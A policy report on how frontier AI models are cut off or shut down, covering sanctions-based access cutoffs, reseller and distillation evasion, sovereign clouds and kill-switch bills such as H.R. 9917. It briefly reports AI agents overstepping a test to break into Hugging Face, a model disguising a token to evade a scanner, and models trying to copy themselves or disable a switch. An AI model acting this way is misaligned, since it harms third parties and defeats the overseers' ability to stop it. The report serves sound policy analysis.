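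Fable 5 returned with a new classifier trained to recognize the method in Amazon's report. Anthropic says the classifier blocks that method more than 99% of the time and sends blocked requests to Opus 4.8. It also blocks more harmless requests than before during ordinary programming, and some users complained within days that the model had become worse. According to Anthropic, researchers at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation considered both the old and the new safeguards extraordinarily strong. If they did consider the old safeguards that strong, it is harder to see why the model had to be offline while Anthropic improved them.

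Anthropic also promised the government earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, prompt notice of serious bypasses, and computing power for federal testing. It began working with Amazon, Microsoft, Google and others to draft a common scale for the severity of a bypass. The proposed scale is based on how far the bypass takes an attacker beyond existing tools, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how much work it takes to use, and how easily others could find it. By Anthropic's account, Amazon's method would score low on at least the first of these criteria. For the most severe cases, Anthropic promises to begin "deploying preliminary mitigations" as soon as it confirms the severity, but it doesn't commit to withdrawing the model.

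## Sanctions and access cutoffs by governments and firms

The June order covered only foreigners, but everyone lost access to the models because Anthropic couldn't tell which users were foreign. A supplier that can tell its customers apart can cut off some and keep the model running for the rest. Software and cloud companies have done this for years, often to comply with sanctions, and AI developers now do it too, mostly to Chinese companies.

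Such a cutoff works only as long as the excluded customers stay out. It can be the right response to a known attacker, but it doesn't help with a fault in the model, because the remaining customers still use the same model.

### From a listing to a closed account

A cutoff starts with a government's sanctions list or a company's own policy. These only describe who must lose access, so someone at the supplier has to identify the matching accounts.

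The simplest check is to compare customers' names with the sanctions list. This misses subsidiaries with different names, so suppliers also look at ownership. The US Treasury treats a company as sanctioned if sanctioned owners together hold at least 50% of it, and it applies this test at every link in a chain of ownership. Suppose a sanctioned company owns 60% of a holding company, which owns 60% of a software firm. The sanctioned company's economic share of the software firm is only 36% (0.6 × 0.6), but the Treasury treats both the holding company and the software firm as sanctioned, because each has a sanctioned majority owner.

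Suppliers can also check where a customer is and how it pays. An IP address usually shows the customer's country, but a VPN can disguise the location. A bank card shows where the issuing bank is, which is little help if a foreign subsidiary or a reseller pays the bill.

The supplier can close an account at the gateway within minutes of finding it. The customer can then appeal to the supplier, ask the government for a licence or removal from the list, or go to court. It can also look for a way around the block.

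### Microsoft's three disputed cutoffs

On July 18, 2025, the EU imposed sanctions on Nayara Energy, an Indian oil refiner, primarily because the Russian oil company Rosneft owned 49.13% of it (WorldECR, 2025). The EU listed Nayara by name, so the sanctions applied even though Rosneft's stake would have fallen short of a 50% ownership test. Microsoft then suspended its services to Nayara. Nayara said its employees lost access to Outlook and Teams without notice (Profit, *Russia-backed Indian refiner sues Microsoft over suspended services*, 2025). It also said it lost access to its own data, although it had paid for its licences in full (The Week, *Microsoft suspends services to Nayara co sues firm in Delhi High Court*, 2025).

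Nayara sued for breach of contract. Rediff (2025) dates the cutoff to Monday, July 28, but the Delhi High Court issued notice to Microsoft that day, so the services may have stopped earlier. Microsoft restored them at 10 a.m. on Wednesday, before the hearing, and Nayara withdrew its petition (Thyagarajan, *Nayara Energy withdraws plea against Microsoft after services restored*). The court therefore never ruled on whether Microsoft had the right to suspend the services.

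Microsoft probably had some freedom to change its mind, because it is an American company that was serving an Indian customer and the sanctions were European. Free Press Journal's *Microsoft Restores Services To Nayara, Lawsuit Disposed Of* reports that Microsoft told the press it was in discussions with the EU. Nayara had to scale back its refinery that month, but Hydrocarbon Processing's *Microsoft restores services to Russia-backed Nayara Energy* (2025) attributes this to a shortage of fuel storage and to shipowners wanting to end their contracts.

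On February 6, 2025, President Trump ordered sanctions against Karim Khan, the prosecutor of the International Criminal Court in The Hague. The court used Microsoft, a US company, for email, so the sanctions came from its supplier's own government. In May, the Associated Press reported that Khan had lost access to his Microsoft email and moved to Proton Mail, a Swiss service.

The sanctions led to Khan losing access to his account, but whether Microsoft or the court's own staff closed it is still in dispute. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, denied that the company had ended or suspended services to the court. In its written statement, Microsoft (2025) said that its contacts with the court about the matter began in February, and it referred to the "disconnection of its sanctioned official," which confirms that Khan lost access but not who disconnected him.

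Anyone who provides technological services to a sanctioned person risks up to 20 years in prison or a fine of $1 million, according to Justice Info's *How sanctions can weaponize US tech against the ICC*. By the end of 2025 the US had sanctioned eleven officials of the International Criminal Court (ICC). Even the Coalition for the ICC, a network of civil society groups that supports the court, was unsure what counted as "material support." Faced with these penalties and this uncertainty, an American supplier may cut off more people than the law requires, which is known as overcompliance. The Dutch government has been talking to the court's suppliers to prevent this.

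Microsoft's third cutoff was its own decision. On August 6, 2025, The Guardian reported that an Israeli military intelligence unit was storing recordings of Palestinians' phone calls on Microsoft's cloud. Microsoft announced a review on August 15. On September 25, Smith told employees in *Update on ongoing Microsoft review* that the company had "ceased and disabled a set of services", including cloud storage and AI, to a unit of Israel's defence ministry. Microsoft continued other work for the Israeli government.

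The unit had fifty days to prepare between the article and the cutoff. The Guardian later reported that the unit had moved the data out of Microsoft's data centre in the Netherlands soon after the first article and planned to put it on Amazon's cloud. If so, Microsoft ended its own involvement but did not stop the surveillance.

### Cloud and software limits on Russia

The US and the EU have also cut off whole classes of customer in Russia. In December 2023 the EU banned the sale of business management and industrial design software to the Russian government and companies in Russia, but allowed existing contracts to run until March 20, 2024. The ban covered programs for accounting, customer records and engineering drawings, among others. The Russian reseller Softline told its customers that Microsoft would cut off their access to its cloud products on that date, and later that Microsoft had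 postponed the cutoff to the end of the month.

On June 12, 2024, the US Treasury announced a similar measure, which took effect three months later. It bars American companies from providing anyone in Russia with IT consulting, or with support and cloud services for the same two kinds of software. It makes an exception for Russian subsidiaries of American companies.

In October 2025 the EU extended its sanctions on Russia to AI services, including access to models. This came closer to cutting off a frontier model than the earlier sanctions packages did, but it probably changed little at first because OpenAI and Anthropic already did not serve Russia.

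Sanctions and access cutoffs affect hosted products far more than installed ones. A Russian engineer with design software on an office computer may be able to keep using it without updates for years, while a colleague who uses the cloud version loses access the day the account closes. The same goes for AI models. A Russian company can keep running open-weight models it has already downloaded, whatever the EU or the US decides.

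### How AI developers have cut off Chinese users

OpenAI has never offered its models directly in China, but for a long time many Chinese programmers could reach them anyway. In late June 2024, the company emailed some of them to say that it would block traffic from unsupported countries starting July 9. Alibaba, Baidu and Zhipu quickly offered free credits or help with switching to their own models. The block didn't cover Microsoft, which continued to offer OpenAI's models to eligible Chinese business customers through its Azure cloud.

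On September 4, 2025, Anthropic went further in *Updating restrictions of sales to unsupported regions* (2025), barring any organization whose ownership puts it under the control of an unsupported country such as China, wherever it operates. This includes companies more than 50% owned, directly or indirectly, by companies based in unsupported countries. Anthropic argued that Chinese law can compel a parent company to share data or help the intelligence services, and that having a subsidiary elsewhere doesn't prevent this. The rule covers control as well as majority ownership, so a company with a 49% Chinese owner might still lose access. Anthropic didn't explain in the announcement how it calculates ownership through a chain of part-owned companies.

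Enforcing the rule took much longer than writing it. In early July 2026, ten months after the rule, Anthropic was closing accounts following reports that the Chinese companies Ant and ByteDance had kept using Claude through overseas subsidiaries, VPNs and clouds such as Azure, according to Free Press Journal's *Anthropic Reportedly Moves Tightens Rules After Chinese Firms Bypass Claude Ban*. A subsidiary that buys Claude from a cloud company may never appear among Anthropic's accounts, so Anthropic depends partly on the cloud company to check who owns its customers.

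OpenAI and Google, by contrast, confirmed in July 2026 that they were selling AI services to Singapore subsidiaries of Alibaba, Baidu and Tencent (Constantin, 2026, *OpenAI and Google are selling AI to blacklisted Chinese firms*, citing a Financial Times investigation). The Pentagon lists all three parent companies as having ties to the Chinese military, but the list doesn't prohibit these sales. OpenAI said it serves Chinese-owned companies in places where it can watch for misuse, because "we don't think nationality alone should decide access" (quoted in The News International, 2026, *OpenAI, Google sold AI access to blacklisted China firms*).

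OpenAI cuts off customers over their conduct. InternetUA's *Дочірні структури китайських техгігантів мали доступ до моделей OpenAI та Google* (2026) reports that in June 2026 OpenAI suspended API users linked to Alibaba on suspicion of distilling its models to train competing ones, and told the US government. Judging customers by conduct is fairer than judging them by ownership, since it doesn't exclude a Singapore company that only wants help with its accounts. But OpenAI has to detect the distillation first, and by then the customer may have most of the answers it wanted.

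The newest government measure, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026), restricts access to computing power. Since it took effect on November 19, exporters have needed a licence to supply advanced chips to overseas data centers that provide significant computing power to companies based in China and other countries under a US arms embargo. The data centers must check their customers' direct and indirect owners. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026) notes that the rule applies based on the ultimate parent's location, so it also covers these companies' subsidiaries in places like Singapore. The bureau says it aims to keep these companies from training advanced models on American chips, so the rule doesn't settle whether OpenAI may sell them access to its models.

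| Cutoff | Warning | Time to restoration |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft and Nayara, July 2025 | None, according to Nayara | About 2 days |
| The ICC prosecutor's email, 2025 | Microsoft and the court were in contact from February | None reported; Khan changed provider |
| Microsoft and the Israeli unit, September 2025 | 41 days from the announced review | None announced |
| EU software ban on Russia, 2023 | About 3 months | No end date set |
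| US cloud and IT limits on Russia, 2024 | 3 months | No end date set |
| OpenAI's block on traffic from China, 2024 | About 2 weeks | No end date set |
| Anthropic's ownership rule, September 2025 | None announced | No end date set |
| OpenAI and Alibaba-linked users, June 2026 | Not disclosed | None announced |

Long notice makes sense when the aim is to end a business relationship, because customers need time to move their records, but it would be a mistake in an emergency. Three months' notice would give a customer time to finish its project, set up a replacement, or collect the model's answers for distillation.

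### Resellers and false accounts

Customers who lose access can often buy it from resellers. Around six of the 30 or so tenants in one Beijing office building sell access to American models, according to an occupant quoted in The Information's *How China’s Token Resellers Create an Anthropic Gray Market*. Such resellers advertise openly, take payment in yuan through WeChat or Alipay, and forward each request through an account registered abroad, according to *Inside the Black Market for America’s Artificial Intelligence* (Feldman, 2026). The developer sees a foreign account with a foreign payment method and may not know how many people use it.

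China's gray market sells access to US AI models for about a tenth of the official price, according to a ZDNet Korea column by 안 (2026), *중국의 토큰 그레이마켓...미국AI 정가 10%에 판매*. A reseller that paid the list price would lose 90 cents on every dollar of use, so it must be getting access for less or selling something else. It may be using stolen bank cards and API keys, or giving customers a different model from the one they paid for.

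*Real Money, Fake Models* (Zhang, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) found evidence of this. The study identified 17 unofficial services used in 187 academic papers and audited three popular ones in detail. All three offered the same eight models, making 24 offers to test. The researchers compared each offer's answers to carefully chosen questions with those of known models. Eleven of the 24 failed this test, and another three differed substantially from the official version. On a set of medical exam questions, Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash scored about 84% through Google's own service but only about 37% through the resellers.

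These tests can't prove which model was answering, and the results for three services may not hold for the other 14. Still, they suggest that a count of resellers' customers overstates how many people have got around a cutoff, because some customers are paying for a weaker model sold under a famous model's name. The services are also unreliable in other ways. Individuals with no verifiable identity ran 15 of the 17, and four had closed by the time Zhang and colleagues finished writing.

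Well-funded companies get around access cutoffs much more successfully than ordinary customers of resellers. Anthropic's *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026) accuses three Chinese developers, DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax, of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to hold more than 16 million exchanges with Claude. That averages about 670 exchanges per account, which a busy programmer could easily reach. Because no single account has to look suspicious, Anthropic has to find connections between accounts.

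By September 2026 Anthropic was accusing seven Chinese developers of distilling Claude, and attributed 151 million exchanges to a single campaign by Alibaba, according to ClawBeat's *Anthropic Says Seven China-Based AI Labs Ran Industrial-Scale Claude Distillation Attacks* (2026). That is more than nine times the February total for three companies. Some of the increase may reflect better detection. Anthropic also campaigns for stricter export controls, so it has an interest in showing that the problem is large. But even if its figures are several times too high, they show that a determined company could use a model on a very large scale for months after being banned by the developer.

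Closing accounts still makes evasion more expensive and less dependable, because a company has to keep buying new accounts and risks losing access halfway through a project. That matters a lot to an ordinary business, which wants invoices, support and uninterrupted service, but less to a developer that needs a large set of answers once. If an agent is already doing harm, closing its operator's account may stop it only briefly, because an operator who has already bought several accounts can switch to another almost at once.

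### The move to open-weight models

A customer who has lost a hosted model can also switch to a downloaded one, which nobody can take away. Lo (2026), in *US Anthropic ban is best advert for Chinese AI*, argued during the June suspension that cutting off non-Americans would draw the world's attention to China's open models. This is an opinion column, and a suspension of less than three weeks is weak evidence of any lasting shift. Still, a company in Jakarta or Munich that lost access to Fable 5 on a Friday night has a reason to keep a downloaded model in reserve, even one that is some months behind.

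When a cutoff moves cautious, law-abiding companies to their own copies of a model, no developer can block or withdraw those copies. Any future stop will therefore reach fewer companies, and the cutoff achieves little to make up for that.

Restrictions on chips and distillation might slow this shift. In late November 2026, The Information's *Chinese AI Firms Confront Dire Future as U.S. Tightens Access to Chips* reported that the US government and American developers were both clamping down on methods that Chinese developers had long relied on. If Chinese open-weight models fall further behind as a result, fewer customers will want them as replacements.

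### Would a sovereign cloud survive an American order?

The ICC case alarmed European governments because nearly all of them rely on the same few American suppliers. Critics quoted in heise online's *Criminal Court* said these governments urgently needed alternatives. Governments and companies have since tried several kinds of protection, most of which work better against a cutoff the supplier chooses than against one the US government orders.

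Contract guarantees are the weakest protection against a cutoff. In April 2025 Microsoft promised to contest in court any government order to suspend its cloud services in Europe, and to write this promise into its contracts with European governments. A lawsuit helps only if a judge suspends the order quickly. Until then Microsoft would have to obey or risk criminal penalties, and no contract can oblige it to break American law. Microsoft did restore Nayara's services quickly, around the time Nayara made its contract claim, but the American government had not ordered that cutoff.

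A sovereign cloud is meant to keep a country's data and services under local control. Amazon opened one in Germany in January 2026, run by a German subsidiary with staff in the EU. Amazon says the cloud can operate while disconnected from the rest of the company's network, and that the cloud's staff have access to a copy of the source code needed to maintain it. Nobody has tested the arrangement against a real sanctions order, but the subsidiary might lawfully continue for a time, because US sanctions usually bind American companies and citizens rather than their foreign subsidiaries. Its American parent could not help it, however, and the US government could write an order that covered subsidiaries too.

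Local ownership gives better protection. Bleu, a company owned by the French firms Orange and Capgemini, offers Microsoft's cloud software from its own data centers in France. An order to Microsoft would probably end Bleu's software updates, but it would not directly require Bleu to switch anything off. The service would become risky to use after some months without security fixes. Bleu would have those months to move its customers elsewhere, while Nayara says it had no notice.

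A supplier cannot cut a customer off from open-source software. On October 31, 2025, the ICC confirmed that it was switching from Microsoft Office to openDesk, an open-source package developed by a German state-owned company. If that company closed, the court could keep using the software and pay someone else to maintain it. Switching takes time. The German state of Schleswig-Holstein needed about six months to move some 40,000 email accounts to open-source software. The ICC still uses Microsoft for other work, including parts of the system prosecutors use to manage evidence.

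Many companies instead keep a second supplier, which protects them against an outage or a dispute with one company, as the Israeli unit's reported move to Amazon suggests. If both suppliers are American, a single sanctions order can bind both on the same day. A European company that wanted a backup against such an order would need a non-American supplier, such as the French developer Mistral, and would have to check that this supplier doesn't rent American servers.

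European law could also forbid companies to obey American sanctions. An EU blocking statute has prohibited European companies from complying with some of them since 1996. Large European companies still left Iran when the US restored sanctions in 2018, because they had more to lose in the American market than from European fines.

Frontier AI adds dependencies. In September 2025, SAP and OpenAI announced a service for the German public sector that would run OpenAI's models on a cloud owned by SAP, a German company. That cloud uses Microsoft's technology, and the AI chips are also American. German ownership would protect the service from some orders to Microsoft, but it would not help if the US required OpenAI to withdraw the model, unless the weights were on German machines and the operator was willing and able to keep running them without permission.

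A customer is most likely to keep access through a cutoff if it already holds the model and can run it on its own chips. The Pentagon had this arrangement with Claude Gov, which Anthropic said it could not switch off. A foreign government would need a developer willing to hand over a closed model on the same terms, or have to accept an open-weight one. It would also need people at home with the authority and technical means to stop that copy in an emergency, since the developer no longer could.

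## Bills that would require a shutdown capability

Anthropic was able to carry out the June order, but no American law had required it to keep that ability. Since 2024, lawmakers have proposed bills that would require developers to build a shutdown capability before it is needed. None has become law, and the bills differ a good deal on which copies of a model a developer would have to be able to shut down.

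### SB 1047 and the "full shutdown"

California's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (SB 1047) passed both houses of the Legislature in late August 2024, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on September 29. It would mainly have covered models trained with more than 10^26 arithmetic operations at a cost of more than $100 million.

Before starting to train such a model, a developer would have had to "implement the capability to promptly enact a full shutdown." A full shutdown meant "the cessation of operation" of the model's training, and of the model and all its derivatives that the developer controlled. Derivatives included exact copies, lightly retrained versions and copies combined with other software. To comply, a developer would have needed a reliable list of the copies it controlled.

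The duty would have begun before training because a model can do harm before it goes on sale, as OpenAI's test agents did in July 2026. The developer would have chosen the conditions for a full shutdown, but it would have had to describe them in detail in its safety protocol and publish the protocol with only certain sensitive parts removed. From 2026, an outside auditor would have checked the developer's compliance every year.

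The bill didn't define "promptly," and it gave no official the power to order a shutdown directly. The attorney general could have asked a court for an injunction, or sued for a penalty if a violation caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. The maximum penalty was 10% of the cost of the computing power used in training for a first violation and 30% for later ones.

During a full shutdown, the developer would also have had to consider, as appropriate, the risk of disrupting critical infrastructure. This requirement would not have prevented a shutdown, but a developer often doesn't know which hospitals or power companies depend on its model.

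Operators of large computing clusters also had to be able to promptly shut down any resources a customer was using to train or run models, if that customer used enough computing power to train a covered model. A cloud company could do this because it could stop the machines without having to identify the model on them.

The definition of a cluster left out most data centers of the time. It required a theoretical capacity of at least 10^20 operations per second. Nvidia's H100, a leading AI chip in 2024, can perform about 10^15 per second at 16-bit precision:

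10^20 operations per second ÷ 10^15 per chip = 100,000 chips

About 25,000 chips would have been enough at their fastest advertised setting. Either number is far more than a thief would need to run a stolen copy. The fines for operators were also small, at up to $50,000 for a first violation and $100,000 for each later one.

### Copies the developer doesn't control

The first draft of SB 1047, from February 2024, defined a full shutdown more broadly than the final text. It covered a model, "including all copies and derivative models," on all computers in the custody, control or possession of "a person," without specifying which person. A developer could reasonably have worried that this included everyone who had downloaded its weights. The final text applied the words "controlled by a developer" to both the model and its derivatives. An exact copy on a stranger's computer still counted as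 a derivative, but the developer no longer had to be able to shut it down.

Critics continued to object that the shutdown rule would deter companies from publishing weights. Fei-Fei Li, a Stanford computer scientist, argued in a Fortune essay in August 2024 that programmers would hesitate to build on a model if they feared that someone might shut it down. Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote the bill, replied that the duty applied only to models in the developer's control. He was right about the amended shutdown rule, but developers still had a reason to keep weights private, because the bill also required them to take reasonable care to prevent critical harm from derivatives, including ones they didn't control.

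Wiener also concedes in his reply that the off-switch would not reach downloaded copies. Suppose a developer publishes a model's weights and runs 2,000 of the 10,000 instances in use. It could shut down its own 2,000 within a minute and comply fully with SB 1047 while the other 8,000 kept running. Extending the duty to those 8,000 would have amounted to a ban on publishing the weights of covered models, because no developer can shut down copies that other people run.

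In his veto message, Newsom objected that the bill singled out the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones could be as dangerous, and that it applied regardless of whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He did not base the veto on the shutdown requirement.

### Disclosure laws in California and New York

In 2025 Wiener introduced SB 53, a transparency bill. A committee amendment would have required developers to disclose their ability to shut down a model, but not to have that ability. The law Newsom signed on September 29, 2025 left this requirement out. It requires large developers to publish how they identify and respond to critical safety incidents, but they don't have to build a shutdown capability or mention one.

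New York's RAISE Act, which Governor Kathy Hochul signed in December 2025, has no shutdown requirement either. The legislature had passed a version that would have barred large developers from deploying a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, but negotiations with Hochul brought the law closer to SB 53. The final law requires developers to report safety incidents within 72 hours, while California allows 15 days for most incidents.

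Both laws could help officials detect a dangerous model if they read the reports quickly, but neither law gives them the power to stop it.

### What the AI Kill Switch Act would require

The *AI Kill Switch Act* (H.R. 9917), a U.S. House bill, would require a shutdown capability and let the federal government order its use. Ted Lieu, a California Democrat, and Nathaniel Moran, a Texas Republican, introduced it on July 23, 2026, two days after OpenAI disclosed its part in the Hugging Face attack. Their draft is dated July 13, so the bill was not simply a response to that attack.

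H.R. 9917 covers AI systems whose development used more than $100 million worth of computing power at current US cloud prices, so a model could drop out as computing gets cheaper. If prices fell by 30% a year, computing power worth $150 million would be worth $105 million after one year and $73.5 million after two, putting the model below the threshold even though it would be just as capable. The Department of Homeland Security (DHS) would have to update the definitions every year, which would give it a chance to prevent this. SB 1047 used the price at the start of training, so a covered model generally stayed covered.

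To be covered, a company must also offer the system to others through a hosted service or something similar, and must have earned at least $500 million from it in the previous calendar year. A cloud company that runs someone else's model could qualify if it earned enough. A business that only rents out servers probably would not, and the bill places no duty on data centers or power suppliers. A new company whose first model succeeded in February could not be covered until the following January. The bill would probably cover an established developer's new model from its first day, because the required abilities apply to any covered technology of a covered company.

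Acting through its cybersecurity agency, CISA, DHS would issue a rule requiring each company to be able to stop inference, cut off users' access, suspend particular accounts or patterns of use, and shut the system down. The bill doesn't define the difference between shutting down and stopping inference. DHS would also have to consider requiring milder measures, such as slowing the model, disabling one of its capabilities or moving customers to an earlier version. This list resembles the one in O'Brien and colleagues' 2023 paper, and the bill even uses the term "deployment-corrections framework."

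| Step | Time limit in H.R. 9917 |
|---|---|
| DHS issues the rule on shutdown abilities | 90 days after the bill becomes law |
| DHS publishes voluntary standards for shutting down a model | 180 days after the bill becomes law |
| The company reports a covered incident | 15 days after learning of it |
| The company carries out an order | None |
| The company confirms that it has done so | "As soon as practicable" |
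| The company asks DHS to reconsider | 48 hours after the order |
| DHS answers | 5 days after the request |
| The company asks the federal appeals court in Washington for review | 60 days after the order |

Under the bill, DHS's deadline for requiring an off-switch would fall three months before its deadline for publishing advice on building one. An order would stay in force while DHS reconsidered it, and if DHS didn't answer within five days, the company's request for reconsideration would be denied. The bill sets no expiration date for orders.

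After a stop, DHS must verify the company's confirmation through an audit, inspection or other means. This is sensible, given that Fable 5 was still answering after Anthropic had listed it as suspended. The company must also preserve the weights and its records of the system's operation so an investigator could examine them later.

Defying an order could cost a company up to $20 million a day, and other violations up to $2 million. DHS must give notice and an opportunity for a hearing before it imposes either fine. A fine of $20 million a day comes to $7.3 billion a year, so a developer with more revenue than that from a model could cover the fine from that revenue. The bill also lets DHS refer a case to the attorney general, who can sue. In an emergency, a court order would probably matter more than the fine.

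H.R. 9917 exempts a violation from penalties if a technical defect caused it and the company corrects the defect within 30 days of discovering it. A company whose off-switch failed in a real emergency might therefore owe nothing if it repaired the switch within that time. SB 1047 would have required annual audits, which might have found such a defect before an emergency. H.R. 9917 doesn't explicitly require companies to test the switch, although DHS could perhaps add this requirement by rule.

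### What counts as an incident

DHS could issue an order only after determining that a covered incident had occurred, in consultation with the Secretary of Commerce and the Director of National Intelligence. Tom's Hardware's *Kill switches for most powerful AI models proposed by Bipartisan bill* describes a power to act when a deployed model causes catastrophic harm. The bill does cover unintended conduct that kills at least 10 people or causes at least $100 million in damage, but its other triggers require no harm at all:

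- interference with a lawful instruction to shut the system down
- concealment by the system of a capability, intention or action from a monitoring or shutdown mechanism
- a "loss-of-control scenario," in which the system pursues a goal that its developer or operator did not intend

Examples of a loss of control include a system changing its own safety restrictions or gaining access to its own weights without authorization. These triggers let DHS act before anyone is hurt, but some cover fairly ordinary misbehavior. OpenAI's long-horizon model disguised a login token to get it past a scanner while staff were using the model for work, so the episode would probably count as concealment. Summer Yue's runaway email agent might count as a loss of control if it ran on a covered model.

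DHS would have to respond to each incident proportionately, so it could not reasonably shut down a model nationwide over one involving a single inbox. But companies might have to report many minor incidents, which could make an important one hard to find.

The triggers in H.R. 9917 fit misuse by people less well. The bill would probably not have authorized an order in the June dispute over Fable 5, which began when researchers found a way around the model's safeguards. The model had not resisted a shutdown or chosen its own goal, and nobody had shown that it had caused $100 million in damage. The milder measures that DHS must consider require only evidence of a "credible risk" of an incident, but the emergency power requires an incident that has already happened.

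### Open weights and installed copies

H.R. 9917 would require a company to be able to stop inference "of a covered technology of such covered entity," but it doesn't limit this duty to copies the company controls. Read literally, the duty could cover a copy that a stranger has downloaded. The developer can't stop that copy, so under this reading it would break the law by publishing the model's weights. California legislators removed the same ambiguity from SB 1047.

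The sponsors probably didn't intend this. When Lieu argued for the bill in August, he cited hacks by advanced closed-weight models (Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, *‘AI Kill Switch’ bill needs to be passed this year*, 2026). The bill also directs DHS to consider how a model's weights are made available when it updates the definitions, so the department could exempt downloaded copies. A developer that only publishes weights and doesn't run a service might not be covered at all. Systems offered solely for personal, academic or noncommercial use are exempt.

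The same wording causes a problem for models that customers run themselves. Anthropic has no way to shut down the copies of Claude Gov on the Pentagon's networks. If DHS applied the duty to those copies, Anthropic would be in violation for giving the Pentagon the independence it wanted. SB 1047 exempted products to the extent that its requirements strictly conflicted with a federal contract, but H.R. 9917 has no such exemption.

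Congress could fix this by adding the words "controlled by the covered entity." The bill would then have the same gap in coverage as SB 1047, and that gap is larger now because the best open-weight models are much more capable than they were in 2024.

### H.R. 9917 and the July 2026 incident

Broadband Breakfast's *Rep. Ted Lieu Carries an AI Kill Switch Bill* (2026) notes that the bill might not apply to the attack its sponsors cite. A covered incident must occur "outside of red-teaming or other structured testing," and OpenAI's agents were taking a hacking test. The article adds that the bill covers systems offered to others, and OpenAI had not released the model. The text gives DHS a stronger case on this second point than the article suggests, because the condition about offering a system to others is part of the definition of a covered company, which OpenAI would presumably meet through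 its products. The rule on shutdown abilities could then apply to OpenAI's unreleased models too, if they cost enough to develop.

The testing exclusion is the bigger obstacle. DHS could argue that the test ended when the agents broke into Hugging Face, because the bill defines red-teaming as testing in a controlled environment and Hugging Face's production systems were not part of one. OpenAI could answer that the agents were still trying to score well on its test, and that the bill excludes "other structured testing" without requiring a controlled environment. DHS seems to have the better argument, because the attack took place outside the test. But officials and company lawyers should not have to settle this during an emergency.

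SB 53 has a narrower exclusion, which covers a model's deception of its developer only during an evaluation designed to elicit it. Congress could similarly exclude only what stays inside the test environment.

Even if the attack had counted, the reporting deadline would have been too late. If OpenAI's staff had treated the June 27 alert as a covered incident, its report would have been due on July 12, the day after the agents first took data from Hugging Face. SB 1047's 72-hour limit would have required a report by June 30, in time for officials to ask questions before the attack. But the staff might not have reported the alert under either bill, since they saw nothing that required them to stop the test.

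DHS would also have needed to know which company to send the order to. Nobody connected the attack to OpenAI until July 20, when the company was already shutting down the agents, so an order could hardly have sped up containment.

The bill might have been more useful afterward. DHS would have had to verify any shutdown it ordered, and an inspector who asked for a list of every running model from the same family might have found the checkpoint that OpenAI missed until July 29. SB 1047 could have helped earlier if the research model was large enough to be covered. Its shutdown requirement had no exception for testing and applied to derivatives under the developer's control, so before the test began, OpenAI would have needed a way to shut down the model and any such derivatives.

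### Support, objections and the bill's prospects

Americans for Responsible Innovation, an advocacy group, endorsed H.R. 9917 as a commonsense safeguard (MacKenzie, *ARI Applauds Bipartisan AI Kill Switch Act*). Another supporter, quoted by the Office of Rep. Ted Lieu, argues that developers that can monitor and stop their agents will release products faster and win customers in higher-stakes markets. If this is right, developers already have a commercial reason to build the switch without a law. The argument for requiring it is stronger where the switch would benefit people who aren't customers, as it would have benefited Hugging Face in July.

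The campaign group ControlAI argues in *An AI 'Kill Switch'* that governments should have their own shutdown switches, because someone who notices a serious problem in another company's system could need hours or days to persuade the right people to shut it down. H.R. 9917 would only let the government order a company to act, so DHS would still have to reach the company and wait. A government switch would save that time, but an intruder in a government network could also use it to shut down several developers' models.

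*An 'AI kill switch' won't stop doomsday. It will cause it* (2026), an opinion piece in the Washington Examiner, takes a harsher view. It begins by imagining an AI that attacks air traffic control and changes the passwords on its own servers to lock out its operators. A switch that needs one of those passwords would be useless. Semafor notes that models have already been caught trying to copy themselves, hide their motives and disable a switch. These are good reasons to keep the switch out of the model's reach and to have a second way to cut off its machines. H.R. 9917 treats interference with a shutdown as a trigger for an order, but an order doesn't help a company that has lost control of its own switch.

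TechRepublic's *House Bill Proposes Kill Switches for Frontier AI* (2026) notes that an order could disrupt business customers that depend on the model. The bill deals with this partly by having DHS consider backup systems, earlier versions of the model and the risk to critical infrastructure when it writes the rule. A company under an order must also notify users to the extent practicable, but users have no right to advance warning.

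*Who, If Anyone, Should Have a License to Kill AI?* (Klaassen and Frazier, 2026) criticizes proposals for AI kill switches because they leave unclear who would use the switch, what it would shut off, and when that would be justified. H.R. 9917 clearly names the Secretary of Homeland Security as the person who would use it, but is much vaguer about which copies of a model must stop and how serious a loss of control must be to justify a shutdown.

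In late November, the bill was still in the House Homeland Security Committee, according to Broadband Breakfast. Lieu wants to pass it before this Congress ends in early January. If it doesn't pass by then, someone will have to reintroduce it in the next Congress. Lieu will have more influence there, because House Democrats elected him chair of their caucus on November 18 and will hold the majority.

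On September 16, Senator John Kennedy, a Louisiana Republican, tried to advance his AI Emergency Button Act by unanimous consent, a procedure that any single senator can block. The bill would require a kill switch in any advanced AI model sold in the United States but would let companies decide when to use it, according to The Express Tribune's *US Senate blocks AI ‘kill switch’ bill amid debate over superintelligence risks* (2026). Senator Rand Paul, a Kentucky Republican, blocked the attempt and proposed a committee to study the risks, which Kennedy rejected as a further delay.

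Paul asked whether doctors would have to build a kill switch into software that analyzes prescriptions. H.R. 9917 largely avoids this problem with its cost and revenue thresholds, although a prescription tool built on a covered model would stop working if DHS ordered that model off. Kennedy told Fox News that there was "no appetite in my caucus to do anything" (*Rand Paul clashes with fellow Republican over AI 'kill switch'*, 2026), which suggests that even a bill with sponsors from both parties could struggle in the Senate.

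According to MeriTalk, the Ban Artificial Superintelligence Act, introduced in September by Senator Bernie Sanders and Representative Greg Casar, would prohibit systems with dangerous capabilities such as the ability to subvert shutdown commands. To enforce this, regulators would need a test that a capable model couldn't pass by hiding what it can do.

The table compares the bills that would require or might have required an off-switch with the two state laws that require only disclosure.

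| Bill or law | Layer reached | Time limit for a stop | Copies covered | Who may order a stop |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SB 1047, vetoed in 2024 | Developers; operators of very large computing clusters | "Promptly" | Copies the developer controls; models that large customers run on a cluster | A court, at the attorney general's request |
| SB 53, California, 2025 | Developers, for disclosure only | None | None | Nobody under this law |
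| RAISE Act, New York, 2025 | Developers, for disclosure only | None | None | Nobody under this law |
| H.R. 9917, in a House committee | Developers and hosts with enough revenue from a covered system | None in the bill; DHS could set one in an order | Copies the company hosts; unclear for downloaded and installed copies | The Secretary of Homeland Security, after a covered incident |
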